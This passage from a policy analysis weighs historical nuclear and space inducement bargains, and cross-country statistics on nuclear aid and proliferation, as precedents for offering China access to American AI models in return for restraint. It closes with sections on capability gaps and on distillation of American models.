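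In return, India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to permanent IAEA inspection. It would also continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, refrain from selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it, and support talks on a treaty to end the production of bomb material. Congress passed the necessary law in 2006. The suppliers' group granted the exemption in September 2008 after several smaller members resisted it.

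India gave up very little of its weapons programme. It kept its bombs and its existing plutonium, and it could go on making more. It was running or building 22 power reactors and opened 14 of them to inspection, but foreign supply agreements already required inspections at six of those. The other eight of the 22 stayed closed to inspectors, as did its fast breeder reactors, which can produce large amounts of plutonium. India closed CIRUS, the reactor that had made the plutonium for its 1974 test, but the larger Dhruva reactor kept making plutonium for weapons. India did not join the NPT or sign the test-ban treaty.

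India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. Its civil nuclear deal with the United States may have helped, because under American law a test would end the cooperation. But India had declared a moratorium on testing seven years before the deal, so it is hard to say how much the deal contributed.

Indian negotiators also protected India against being cut off. The 2007 cooperation agreement allows the United States to end trade on a year's notice and ask for the return of what it supplied. But the United States also promised to help India build a fuel reserve to guard against interruptions, which weakens the threat to stop supplying it. American diplomacy opened the Indian market, but other countries have made most of the sales. India has since bought uranium from several countries, including Russia, Kazakhstan and Canada. American companies had still not built a reactor there by 2025,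 partly because an Indian law could make suppliers pay for accidents.

Supporters said the deal brought a capable outsider partly into the system. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, backed it for this reason. India would probably not have joined the NPT anyway, so without the deal the eight additional reactors would likely have gone uninspected.

Critics said the deal rewarded India for staying out, since other countries had renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspection of all their nuclear material in return for the same trade. Critics also pointed out that imported uranium for civilian reactors would leave more Indian uranium for bombs. Pakistan asked for a similar deal and did not get one. It then blocked the talks on bomb material, and China sold it more reactors.

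Both arguments have merit. The United States could reasonably judge that limited inspections in India were better than none, even if the deal weakened the case for restraint by other countries. An AI deal that gave China better terms than it gave countries without chip factories would carry the same risk, although few of those countries could follow China's example.

### Russia: a place in the space station

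The offer to Russia centered on a joint scientific project. In 1991 the Soviet trading company Glavkosmos had agreed to sell India's space agency two rocket engines and the technology to make more, for about $350 million. The engines were cryogenic, meaning they burned extremely cold liquid fuel, and India said it wanted them to launch satellites.

Washington feared that the technology could also be used in missiles. It said the sale violated the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), export rules that the United States and other Western countries had created in 1987. Russia was not a member and argued that the engines were unsuitable for weapons. In 1992 the United States imposed two years of sanctions on the seller and the buyer, but neither dropped the contract.

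Logsdon and Millar (2001), in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight*, describe how the two governments reached a deal the following year:

1. In April 1993 President Yeltsin suggested that Russia might cancel the contract if the United States made up the lost revenue. The Americans replied that a role in their space station and access to the commercial launch market were reward enough.
2. In June the United States threatened sanctions on more Russian organisations, which would have kept Russia out of the launch market.
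3. On 15 July Russia agreed to follow the MTCR and to deliver the engines without the technology.
4. On 2 September the two governments signed agreements on missile exports, commercial launches and human space flight. The United States would pay Russia $400 million for its services.
5. In December Russia accepted an invitation to become a full partner in the station.

*US, Russia Agree on MTCR Guidelines* (Scherr 1993) reported that in July the US government said it was not compensating Russia for the lost contract. Yuri Koptev, the head of the Russian space agency, told parliament in Moscow that good relations with the United States would bring in about $600 million, compared with $350 million from India. *Russia's selfish volte face* (India Environment Portal 1993) took this as an admission of pure self-interest. *Space Stations* (Smith 2005) puts NASA's total payments to Russia for space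 station cooperation at about $800 million, more than Koptev had estimated. NASA received long stays on Russia's Mir station and a large module in return, so only part of the money was a reward for restraint.

The space station offer came with a threat, so the case does not show what the offer would have achieved alone. Earlier sanctions without an offer had failed, which suggests that the combination mattered. The agreement was unpopular in Russia. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal*, a group of opponents accused the government of trading away the country's interests for American political support, and parliament decided to review the agreement.

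### What Russia held back

Russia did transfer some of the technology. Sokolski reports in *Space Technology Transfers and Missile Proliferation* that Indian engineers were working in the Russian factories between July and October 1993, before the new rules took effect in November. Indian officials claimed to have received more than four-fifths of the technology. In June 1994, visitors from the American company Motorola saw a detailed model of the Indian rocket at a Russian factory, where staff said they were teaching the Indians how to fit the Russian engine to it. Sokolski considers this a clear violation that Washington let pass.

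The Indian officials had a motive to exaggerate, because they had just lost a contract their space programme depended on. In 1994 a minister told the Indian parliament that the country would make its own engines within four years, according to The Moscow Times' *India Boasts Capability*. India did not successfully fly one until January 2014. Whatever drawings it had received were evidently not enough, and the deal probably delayed its engine by many years.

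But the engine may have had little military value. *Domestic Impact and Proliferation Concerns*, a chapter of a 1995 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains that weapons must always be ready to fire, but cryogenic engines take a long time to prepare. It adds that some related technology could still have helped a missile programme. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) notes that no country has fielded a missile with a cryogenic engine. India's long-range missiles use solid fuel.

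Russia's promise to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime everywhere mattered more to the United States. Russia formally joined in 1995, but reports emerged the next year that Russian organisations were helping Iran with ballistic missiles. The United States imposed sanctions on seven of these organisations in 1998 and three more in January 1999 (Squassoni and Smith, *The Iran Nonproliferation Act and the International Space Station*, 2005). The CIA still described Russian enforcement as lax in 2003.

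Logsdon and Millar asked ten specialists in December 2000 whether the space station had made a difference. Most thought it had, at least among the companies involved. The Russian space agency had set up an export control department, and hardly any of the station's main Russian contractors had been publicly linked to serious violations. One participant disagreed, because the project involved only a small part of the rocket industry and basic missile technology was already widely available.

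The favourable evidence has some weaknesses. Companies that won Western contracts may already have had less need of Iranian money, so their better record does not prove that the contracts changed their behaviour. In 1999 the chairman of the House Science Committee said that organisations under the space agency itself had violated the MTCR. One of the ten specialists had helped to develop the space initiative at the White House. The money most plausibly influenced the companies that received it and had much less effect on the rest of the Russian state. In an AI bargain, a Chinese laboratory that took part in a joint project might likewise become more careful without affecting what the army or other companies did.

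### When the supplier comes to need the recipient

The United States eventually withheld part of the benefit. A law passed in 2000 banned most payments to Russia for the space station unless the president determined that Russia was working to stop missile and weapons transfers to Iran. No president made that determination. Russia stayed in the station partnership but lost those payments.

By then the United States needed Russia too. Bringing Russia in had helped save the space station, which survived a House vote by 216 to 215 in June 1993 and won by more than a hundred votes a year later. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space*, the summary of the 1995 congressional report, warned that completing the station would depend on Russian parts arriving on time. The crew's living quarters did arrive late, and NASA had to pay for a backup module.

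The space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew. While the shuttles were grounded, only Russian Soyuz spacecraft could carry astronauts to the station. Russia had agreed to give NASA free seats only until April 2006, so Congress amended the law in November 2005 to let NASA pay Russia again, even though Russia had not met the original condition. NASA relied on Soyuz again from the shuttle's retirement in 2011 until 2020.

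This dependence made the partnership durable, and Russians and Americans kept sharing the station after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It also made the partnership almost useless for applying pressure, because the United States could not exclude Russia without endangering its own programme. A compute consortium whose members all depended on each other might likewise last without making anyone comply with limits on AI. If each member could run the facility alone, expelling one would be easy, but the others would have less reason to stay.

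The space agreements showed how partners can work together without sharing everything. A 1994 agreement between NASA and its Russian counterpart provided for the free exchange of data needed to connect and test equipment, but excluded detailed designs and manufacturing methods.

### The three bargains compared

| | North Korea | India | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the benefit continuing? | The oil was. The reactors were a lump sum in stages. | Yes, as access to fuel and trade | Yes, as paid work and a role in the station |
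| Could the supplier withhold it? | Yes, and it did in 2002 | Only partly, because India has other suppliers and can stockpile fuel | The money, yes. The role in the station, hardly. |
| Did it raise military capability? | Very little, since nobody finished the reactors | Probably, by leaving more Indian uranium for weapons | It kept missile makers in business, with no clear evidence of better weapons |
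| Did both sides deliver? | No. The reactors were late and North Korea enriched uranium. | Mostly, though American reactor sales did not follow | Mostly, but some technology reached India and Iran |
| How long did it last? | Eight years | Since 2008 | Since 1993, with most payments banned from 2000 to 2005 |

The bargain with North Korea required the most restraint, and it collapsed. North Korea had to stop its main weapons programme, while India only had to open some civilian reactors and Russia had to give up one export contract and tighten its controls. A limit on frontier training would be closer to what North Korea accepted, because China would have to stop doing something it considered important to its security. The long lives of the Indian and Russian deals are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that a deal with China would last.

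Being able to withhold a benefit also did not guarantee a good result. The oil supplied to North Korea was the easiest of these benefits to stop, and stopping it ended the freeze. A supplier with one large benefit can respond to a small violation only by doing nothing or by ending the deal. Several smaller benefits, each tied to a particular promise, would give it more options.

None of the three states gave up its ability to build. North Korea kept its fuel rods and plants, India kept its weapons reactors, and Russia kept its rocket factories. This fits the bargaining models, in which a recipient that gives up that ability has no way left to make the supplier keep its promises.

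### Paying before a state can build

In *Atomic Inducements* (2017), the political scientist Tristan Volpe argues that such offers should come much earlier. His subject is nuclear latency, the ability to make bomb material without having built a bomb. The United States is finding it harder to keep this technology from its allies, because France, Russia and eventually China can supply them on easier terms. Punishing allies also has drawbacks. Volpe therefore proposes "buying out" their enrichment and reprocessing plans with political, economic and military assistance.

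Volpe expects this to work only at the earliest stage, before a country has built something difficult or expensive to trade away. Saudi Arabia and Jordan were promising candidates, but Japan and South Korea already had mature civilian nuclear programmes. Volpe also warns of moral hazard, meaning that countries might start programmes in order to be paid to stop them.

By this reasoning, it is far too late for benefits to persuade China to give up its chip industry as a whole. An offer might have a better chance with the parts that are still weak, such as high-bandwidth memory. The United States could sell China foreign memory on condition that it did not expand its own production. But Beijing would probably see this as an attempt to keep it dependent, and after seeing export controls tighten, it would have little reason to trust the supply. Volpe was also writing about American allies, which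 have more reason than China to trust Washington's promises.

Other offers failed even before a state could build. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, reviews four American attempts from the 1970s and finds a mixed record:

- **South Korea** was secretly planning a nuclear weapon and negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to withdraw its troops and its help with civilian nuclear power, and South Korea cancelled the purchase.
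- **Pakistan** turned down 100 fighter aircraft in 1976 in exchange for giving up a French reprocessing plant. France later cancelled the sale under American pressure, but Pakistan was already turning to uranium enrichment.
- **Iran** rejected a proposal to share a reprocessing plant with other countries, partly because it resented international control. It accepted stricter terms in 1978, but the revolution came before either side signed.
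- **Brazil** bought enrichment and reprocessing technology from West Germany despite American objections. Washington obtained only additional safeguards, and Brazil later mastered enrichment in a secret programme.

Cleary concludes that the overall relationship with Washington mattered most. South Korea depended on American troops for its survival, so it stood to lose much more than a reactor. Pakistan had fought two wars with India without the American support it wanted and was receiving few American weapons, so a threat to withhold aircraft changed little. China's position is closer to Pakistan's than to South Korea's, since it doesn't rely on the United States for its defence.

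Cleary also finds that the United States often put other interests ahead of nonproliferation. President Ford did not raise West Germany's sale to Brazil in meetings with the chancellor of West Germany, a close ally. The Carter administration pressed West Germany over the sale in 1977, without success. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States offered Pakistan $400 million a year in aid despite its enrichment programme, and Pakistan held out for more. South Korea's leaders had hoped the United States would eventually accept their programme as it had accepted Israel's. A recipient of AI benefits could expect the United States to overlook violations when it needed the recipient's help with trade or a war elsewhere.

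### How far these cases can carry a conclusion

North Korea, India and Russia all accepted American offers, so comparing only these three would make inducements look more successful than they are. Cleary's cases include refusals, which partly corrects this bias, but governments may have turned down other offers that never became public. South Korea, the clearest success of the seven cases, responded mainly to a threat.

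It is also hard to know what would have happened without the benefits. North Korea might have built dozens of bombs by 2002, or it might have run out of money for its larger reactors. Russia was desperate for foreign currency in 1993 and might have given up the Indian contract for less. India might have kept its test moratorium without being offered anything.

None of these recipients closely resembled China today. North Korea was poor and isolated, Russia's economy was collapsing, and India was a potential partner against China. All three needed something the supplier could provide fairly cheaply. China is richer, has its own strong AI companies, and regards the United States as its main rival, so it would probably ask for more and trust American promises less.

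The cases show that a capable state will sometimes accept benefits in return for restraint, and that the arrangement can last for years without much trust. They also show some ways it can fail. They cannot show how often inducements work, or whether countries that receive peaceful technology become more likely to seek weapons, because that would require comparing many countries, including those that were never offered anything.

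## What cross-country statistics show about nuclear aid and proliferation

Political scientists have compared most of the world's countries over several decades to find out how often nuclear aid leads to weapons. Their best-supported finding is that countries that get help making bomb material are more likely to get nuclear weapons. They disagree about whether help with reactors and training has the same effect.

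### How the studies work

Researchers start with a table that has one row per country per year. Sweden's row for 1960, for example, would record its wealth, industry, rivals and allies, and the nuclear help it had received by then. It would also record whether Sweden took the step being studied that year, usually starting a weapons programme or acquiring a first weapon. Researchers then use a statistical model to compare rows with and without aid, allowing for the other recorded differences, and estimate how much more likely a country is to take that step after receiving aid.

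An estimate's margin of error depends heavily on how many times the event occurred. Only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and the thousands of rows of data without an acquisition do little to narrow the margin.

### Any peaceful help at all

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) uses the broadest measure of aid, covering more than 2,000 agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000 to share nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats.

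This fits the bargaining models. A state with trained engineers and working reactors can build a weapon more easily, and a dangerous enemy gives it more reason to do so. The effect extended to help that suppliers usually consider harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" nuclear assistance does not exist. If the same were true of AI, a supplier could not make an inducement safe just by leaving out the most dangerous technology.

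But a country can sign an agreement without receiving a reactor. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) lists 24 countries in Fuhrmann's data that signed agreements on nuclear power but had not begun to build a power reactor by 2003. Five of them, Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, sought nuclear weapons at some point, according to the dates Miller uses. Such a country can count as evidence that aid leads to weapons in a study of agreements, but in a study of power reactors it counts as one that sought weapons without a power reactor.

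In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied aid from the IAEA rather than from individual governments. By Miller's account, they found that countries receiving the agency's technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The fuel cycle runs from mining uranium to handling used fuel, including enrichment and reprocessing. This finding suggests that channelling aid through an international body does not remove the risk, even when the same body carries out the inspections.

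### Enrichment, reprocessing and bomb designs

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, counted only "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with designing or building a weapon, large amounts of weapons-grade material, or help with building enrichment or reprocessing plants that could produce it. Twelve countries received such assistance between 1945 and 2000. Three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) acquired nuclear weapons in that period, as did six countries not on the list of recipients.

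Some of this help was extensive. In 1958 Israel had little more than an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working, which mattered because engineers learn much of this work only by doing it.

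Kroenig estimated the effect of sensitive aid in several ways. The confidence intervals below, calculated from the published standard errors, show the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Countries compared | Number of countries | Risk of acquiring a weapon with sensitive aid, relative to without | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries with data | 156 | 8 times | 2.3 to 28 times |
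| Only those with a weapons programme | 18 | 4 times | 1.1 to 17 times |
| Recipients and closely similar non-recipients | 48 | 13 times | 1.7 to 96 times |

The comparison among countries with weapons programmes is the most useful because all 18 were already trying to get the bomb. Wanting the bomb therefore cannot by itself explain why the countries that received aid did better, although some countries may have wanted it more than others.

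All three intervals lie above 1, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear, but its size is very uncertain. The result also depends on a few countries. It holds when Kroenig leaves out any one of China, Israel and Pakistan, but becomes statistically insignificant without any two of them, meaning that chance could easily have produced it.

A country's own industry mattered even more than foreign help. Countries that made steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about 31 times the proliferation risk of otherwise similar countries below that threshold.

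### The dispute over reactors

Kroenig also checked whether help building a research or power reactor had the same effect. Countries that had received such help were, if anything, less likely to acquire weapons, although the difference was statistically significant in only some of the models. Kroenig suggested that the NPT's bargain might be working, with countries giving up the chance to build weapons in return for help with basic research and energy.

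That is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's finding that even research reactors spread weapons. Kroenig was one of four critics who responded to Fuhrmann's article in *International Security*. Their published correspondence (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) includes a reply from Fuhrmann.

The two studies partly disagree because they count different things as aid. Fuhrmann counts an agreement to build a reactor like CIRUS, which produced the plutonium for India's first nuclear explosion, as peaceful cooperation, but Kroenig's definition of sensitive aid excludes reactors. Kroenig's main analysis therefore treats India as a country that got the bomb without sensitive help. That is correct under the definition, but it leaves out the clearest documented case of civilian aid that was used to make a bomb.

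### Why power stations might hold a country back

Miller asked whether countries with nuclear power programmes are more likely to seek weapons, a narrower question than Fuhrmann's. Miller excluded research reactors because many countries have them without ever building a power station. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries built, inherited or began building power reactors and never sought nuclear weapons. Some of them, such as Japan, Finland and West Germany, were in dangerous regions.

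The statistical result for 1954 to 2000 depends on whether unfinished reactors are counted. The table's figures for the number of programmes started are calculated from Miller's percentages.

| Situation in a given year | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| Neither | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
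| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |

Countries with a nuclear power programme are two and a half times as likely to start a weapons programme in a given year than countries without one if reactors under construction count, but less likely if only finished reactors count. Each comparison depends on a handful of decisions by governments, so neither is reliable by itself.

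Miller then ran nine models with three measures of nuclear power and different sets of controls. In seven of them, countries with nuclear power were less likely to seek nuclear weapons, but the difference was never statistically significant. When Miller included unfinished reactors and controlled for wealth and industry, countries with a nuclear power programme had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme. Industrial capacity multiplied those odds by about seven. Miller acknowledges that any effect is hard to detect with so few cases. The results are therefore evidence against a large effect of nuclear power, but they can't rule out a moderate one.

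A nuclear power programme makes a weapon easier to build, but Miller suggests it may also attract attention from foreign governments, which could offset that advantage. Miller examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were seeking weapons. The assessments underestimated progress 15% of the time when the country had a nuclear power programme, and 52% of the time when it did not. The United States was also more than three times as likely to impose sanctions in a given year on a weapons-seeking country with such a programme than on one without (29% against 9%).

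Greater attention did not make American intelligence much more accurate. Assessments of countries with power programmes were right 37% of the time, compared with 33% for other countries, but they were exaggerated 48% of the time, compared with 15%. In an AI agreement, a visible joint programme might likewise make it harder for China to cheat unnoticed but also produce more false accusations, which could end the bargain.

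The other candidate is dependence on suppliers. When Miller was writing, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common kind. A country that built a bomb could lose the fuel for its power stations. When Taiwanese officials discussed American pressure over their nuclear programme in 1977, most thought Taiwan had to accept the American demands, because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled their fuel.

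Miller found similar pressure at work in South Korea and, less directly, in Japan and Sweden. Like Taiwan, all three were allies or friends of the United States, which Miller admits makes them easy cases for the argument. Taiwan and South Korea also faced threats to their American military protection, so it is hard to tell how much the fuel mattered. India and Pakistan continued their nuclear weapons programs despite sanctions, which the United States later waived when it had other priorities.

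### Who asks for aid and who gets it

A government that wants nuclear weapons has a reason to ask for nuclear aid. If enough of them do, aid and weapons will be correlated even if the aid makes no difference. Sweden set up its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to get plutonium for weapons as a by-product. It never built a bomb, but a country with similar plans that did build one would look like a case of reactors leading to weapons, even though the wish for weapons came first.

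Suppliers are also selective. In another study of such agreements, Fuhrmann found that governments give civilian nuclear help to strengthen their allies and their enemies' enemies, and that democracies also give it to strengthen other democracies. Kroenig, in *Exporting the Bomb*, found that sensitive aid also depends mainly on the supplier's strategic position, and that suppliers are more willing to give it to a country with which they share an enemy. A country with a dangerous enemy is thus more likely to receive help, and it is also more likely to want a bomb.

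Statistical controls only partly solve this problem. Kroenig controlled for whether a country had a long-standing rival and matched recipients with non-recipients on that basis. But two countries can have rivals while only one fears invasion, and no dataset measures how badly a government wants the bomb.

Selection can also make aid look safer than it is. If suppliers refuse to build reactors for governments they distrust, the countries that get reactors will be unusually peaceful. This might explain why Kroenig found a lower risk among countries that had received help with reactors. If so, his finding implies less about China, which the United States distrusts and would approach because of its capabilities.

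### When a weapons programme begins

Governments rarely announce that they have started a weapons programme, so researchers have to choose a start date. Miller used dates compiled by the political scientist Christopher Way. Way counts a country as pursuing nuclear weapons once it takes an important step, such as a decision by senior ministers or work on technology that has no other use.

With so few cases, one date can greatly affect the results. Iran began building a power reactor at Bushehr in 1975, but work had stopped by the time it started its weapons programme during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. In the simplest of Miller's models that count unfinished reactors, nuclear power raised the odds of seeking weapons by a factor of about 2.7, which was close to statistically significant. Without Iran, the factor fell to about 2.1 and was far from significant.

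Pakistan's first power reactor started running in December 1972, eleven months after the country's weapons programme began. Nuclear power therefore came first in Pakistan only if a reactor still under construction counts. Argentina is the only country that had a working power reactor before it began to pursue weapons, and scholars disagree about whether it ever intended to acquire them.

North Korea causes a similar problem for Miller's comparison of which weapons programmes succeeded. If North Korea counts as having no nuclear power programme, 44% of weapons programmes in countries with nuclear power succeeded, against 38% in countries without it. If it counts as having one, the figures are 50% and 29%. The only power reactors anyone had begun to build there were those promised as an inducement under the Agreed Framework, and work on them stopped before the first North Korean nuclear test.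 Counting these unfinished reactors as a nuclear power programme can therefore make nuclear power look considerably more dangerous.

Other datasets give different dates, but the main results mostly hold. Kroenig's finding on sensitive aid holds with several alternative dates of acquisition. Miller still finds no significant effect of nuclear power when using two other lists of weapons programmes, once the models control for wealth and industry. But Miller notes that researchers have reported more than thirty supposedly significant predictors of proliferation. With so few countries to study, some are probably flukes.

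### Treaty membership and the power to demand concessions

Kroenig found that countries in the NPT were less likely to get nuclear weapons, as they should be if the nuclear bargain restrains its members. This held in every model that included membership. But a country that does not want nuclear weapons gives up little by joining, so some members would not have built them even outside the treaty. Membership also brings inspections as well as benefits, and the result does not show which of the two matters. Miller left membership out of the main models because a country might join to get nuclear technology. Including it made little difference to the results for nuclear power.

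A good test of inducements would compare countries that were offered reactors in return for restraint with similar countries that were not. These studies instead measure the aid a country received or the reactors it had. They do not record what its government had to promise, or which offers it turned down.

Spaniel tested a different part of the bargain, namely whether being able to build a weapon helps a state get its way. The test compares how states with different levels of nuclear proficiency, roughly their ability to build nuclear weapons, fare in military disputes. If proficiency gives a state bargaining power, its opponents should be less likely to answer its threats with threats or force of their own. Spaniel reports evidence that proficiency does give states bargaining power, and also tried a model in which the effect could reverse at higher levels. Such a reversal would fit the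 theory, in which offering concessions to a state is no longer worthwhile if it can build weapons too easily.

A government that doesn't respond to a threat may be giving way, or it may think the dispute is too minor to fight over. Proficient states also tend to be rich and well armed, which gives their opponents other reasons for caution. The test supports the idea that China's ability to build its own AI chips gives it something to bargain with, but it doesn't show that China would keep its side of the bargain.

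### Type of aid, amount of aid and the size of the recipient

The type of aid probably matters more than the amount. Kroenig found opposite results for sensitive help and for reactors, and Miller found no clear effect from having more power reactors. The main evidence that the amount matters is that countries with more cooperation agreements were more likely to seek weapons. But the number of agreements is a crude measure of aid, since one agreement may cover a small exchange of scientists and another a whole reactor.

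AI suppliers would find it harder than nuclear suppliers to separate sensitive technology from ordinary technology. The nearest counterparts to an enrichment plant or a bomb design are chipmaking equipment, advanced training methods and the weights of a frontier model. Hosted access is more like a reactor that runs on imported fuel, because the supplier can cut it off. This comparison favours hosted access, but Fuhrmann's results on nuclear training are a reason not to assume that everything outside a short list of forbidden technologies is safe.

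It is much less clear that any of these estimates apply to a great power. China is one of the three recipients on Kroenig's list that built the bomb, but it was then a poor country and a Soviet ally. Moscow supplied key parts for China's enrichment and reprocessing plants between 1958 and 1960, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The other recipients included Algeria, Egypt, Libya and Taiwan, none of which could have competed with its supplier. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France all built the bomb without appearing on Kroenig's list of recipients.

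China's position in AI also differs from that of the countries in Miller's main models, which estimate the chance that a country will start a weapons programme and so leave out the years in which it already has one. China already has companies that train advanced AI models, and under an agreement it would be expected to limit them. Miller's estimates do not show how often outside benefits persuade a country to stop or limit an existing programme.

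Miller's evidence on dependence is more relevant because it suggests how a benefit could restrain a state that is able to build. Taiwan expected to get half its electricity from plants that ran on American-controlled fuel and had no quick substitute for it. Access to American models would give Washington similar influence over China only if Chinese companies and public services came to rely on them and could not easily switch to Chinese ones.

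## What the use of AI models so far shows about access as an inducement

As of late 2026, the best Chinese AI models are some months behind the best American ones, so access to American models would be useful to China but not essential. Chinese companies have also been using American models without permission, partly to train competing models.

### Forms of access and what each gives away

A supplier can offer anything from a single answer to the whole model.

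| What the supplier offers | What the recipient gains | What it could learn or copy | Can the supplier end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished results, such as a vaccine design or a list of software flaws | A solution to one problem | The solution, but little about the model that found it | It can only stop sending new ones |
| Hosted access to a narrow model, such as one that reads medical scans | Help in one field | Some of the model's skill in that field | Yes |
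| Hosted access to a general model | Help with most office work, programming and research | Samples of its answers, which can help train a rival model | Yes, within days |
| Model weights | Permanent and private use on its own computers | The whole model, though not the methods and data behind it | No |

With hosted access, the supplier can make the offer safer by monitoring requests, limiting speed or providing an older version. But some of these precautions would remove much of what China wanted.

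Monitoring lets the supplier block dangerous requests and look for copying, but it also shows the supplier what the recipient is working on. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) draws on earlier research into global networks, which found that the states at the centre can cut others off or watch the traffic. A Chinese chip designer would be unlikely to send its plans to an American server. Monitoring would therefore keep Chinese users from using a better model for some of the work where it would help them most.

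Limiting a model's speed, or how many copies the recipient can run at once, does less harm to ordinary users. A doctor who asks a few questions a day would not notice the limits, but a laboratory that wanted to run thousands of copies around the clock for AI research would. The supplier could therefore allow wide use without giving a rival frontier programme much help.

Narrow models are easier to test for dangers than general ones, but Chinese companies can train many narrow ones themselves. An older general model is also safer than a newer one, but China would want it only if it was still better than Chinese models.

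### How far Chinese models trail

Analysts usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models by how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, contrasts this with how long the Chinese developer will need to reach today's American level, which is a forecast and much less certain.

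According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, were 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 3 December 2026. The open-weight model in this comparison is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, so American companies may have reached the same score earlier in private.

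Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Another Epoch AI comparison finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro model about eight months behind. But in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 had shaken American confidence in a lead of six to 12 months.

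*How far behind are open models?* uses nine public and eight private sets of test questions. Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the public sets and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers can tune their models to public questions, even by accident, so the private sets are probably a better guide to performance on new work.

The gap also varies by task. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government evaluation of whether models could turn 41 flaws in browser software into working attacks. The best American models, running without their usual safeguards, achieved the most serious kind of attack on about 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. A reasonable range for the gap in late 2026 is therefore three to ten months, with longer gaps in some dangerous fields.

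### What a gap of some months is worth

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a person would take to do the same work. It estimates that open-weight models trail by about 4.4 months, and that the task length closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, the longest tasks that a model *g* months behind can manage are shorter by a factor of 2^(*g*/5.5).

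Suppose an American model completes 12-hour tasks half the time, which is roughly what Mozilla reports for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. The table below shows which tasks a Chinese user would need an American model for. The last column assumes that the supplier offers only a two-month-old version, which by the same arithmetic completes 9.3-hour tasks half the time.

| Gap | Longest task the Chinese model manages | Tasks that need the current American model | Tasks for which the two-month-old version helps |
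|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8.2 hours | 8.2 to 12 hours | 8.2 to 9.3 hours |
| 4.4 months | 6.9 hours | 6.9 to 12 hours | 6.9 to 9.3 hours |
| 8 months | 4.4 hours | 4.4 to 12 hours | 4.4 to 9.3 hours |

If Chinese models trail American ones by three months, access to the American model adds nothing for tasks shorter than about eight hours, and a Chinese model would probably manage the 12-hour tasks three months later. If the supplier held its models back for three months as a precaution, the offer of access would be worth almost nothing.

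The number of tasks may be a poor measure of their value, because a single result such as a new drug could be worth more than thousands of routine tasks. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that the best closed models keep making even more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. If so, each new American model would renew the value of hosted access, making it a continuing inducement.

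But the gap between open-weight and closed models may not last. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) predicts that the gap between China and the United States probably won't narrow much in the next two to three years, because American companies have far more compute. Neither forecast is reliable enough to support an agreement that has to last for decades.

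The agreement would affect the gap. If China stopped training better models and the United States did not, a three-month gap would grow to 15 months after a year. By Mozilla's rate, the American model would then manage tasks nearly seven times as long. Access would be much more valuable, but China would have given up the training programme that protected it if the promise of access were broken. If both countries stopped, the gap would stay at about three months and the offer of access would remain modest.

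### Training a rival model on American answers

Hosted access can leak a model's capabilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report drawing on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how such work has since spread from universities to industry.

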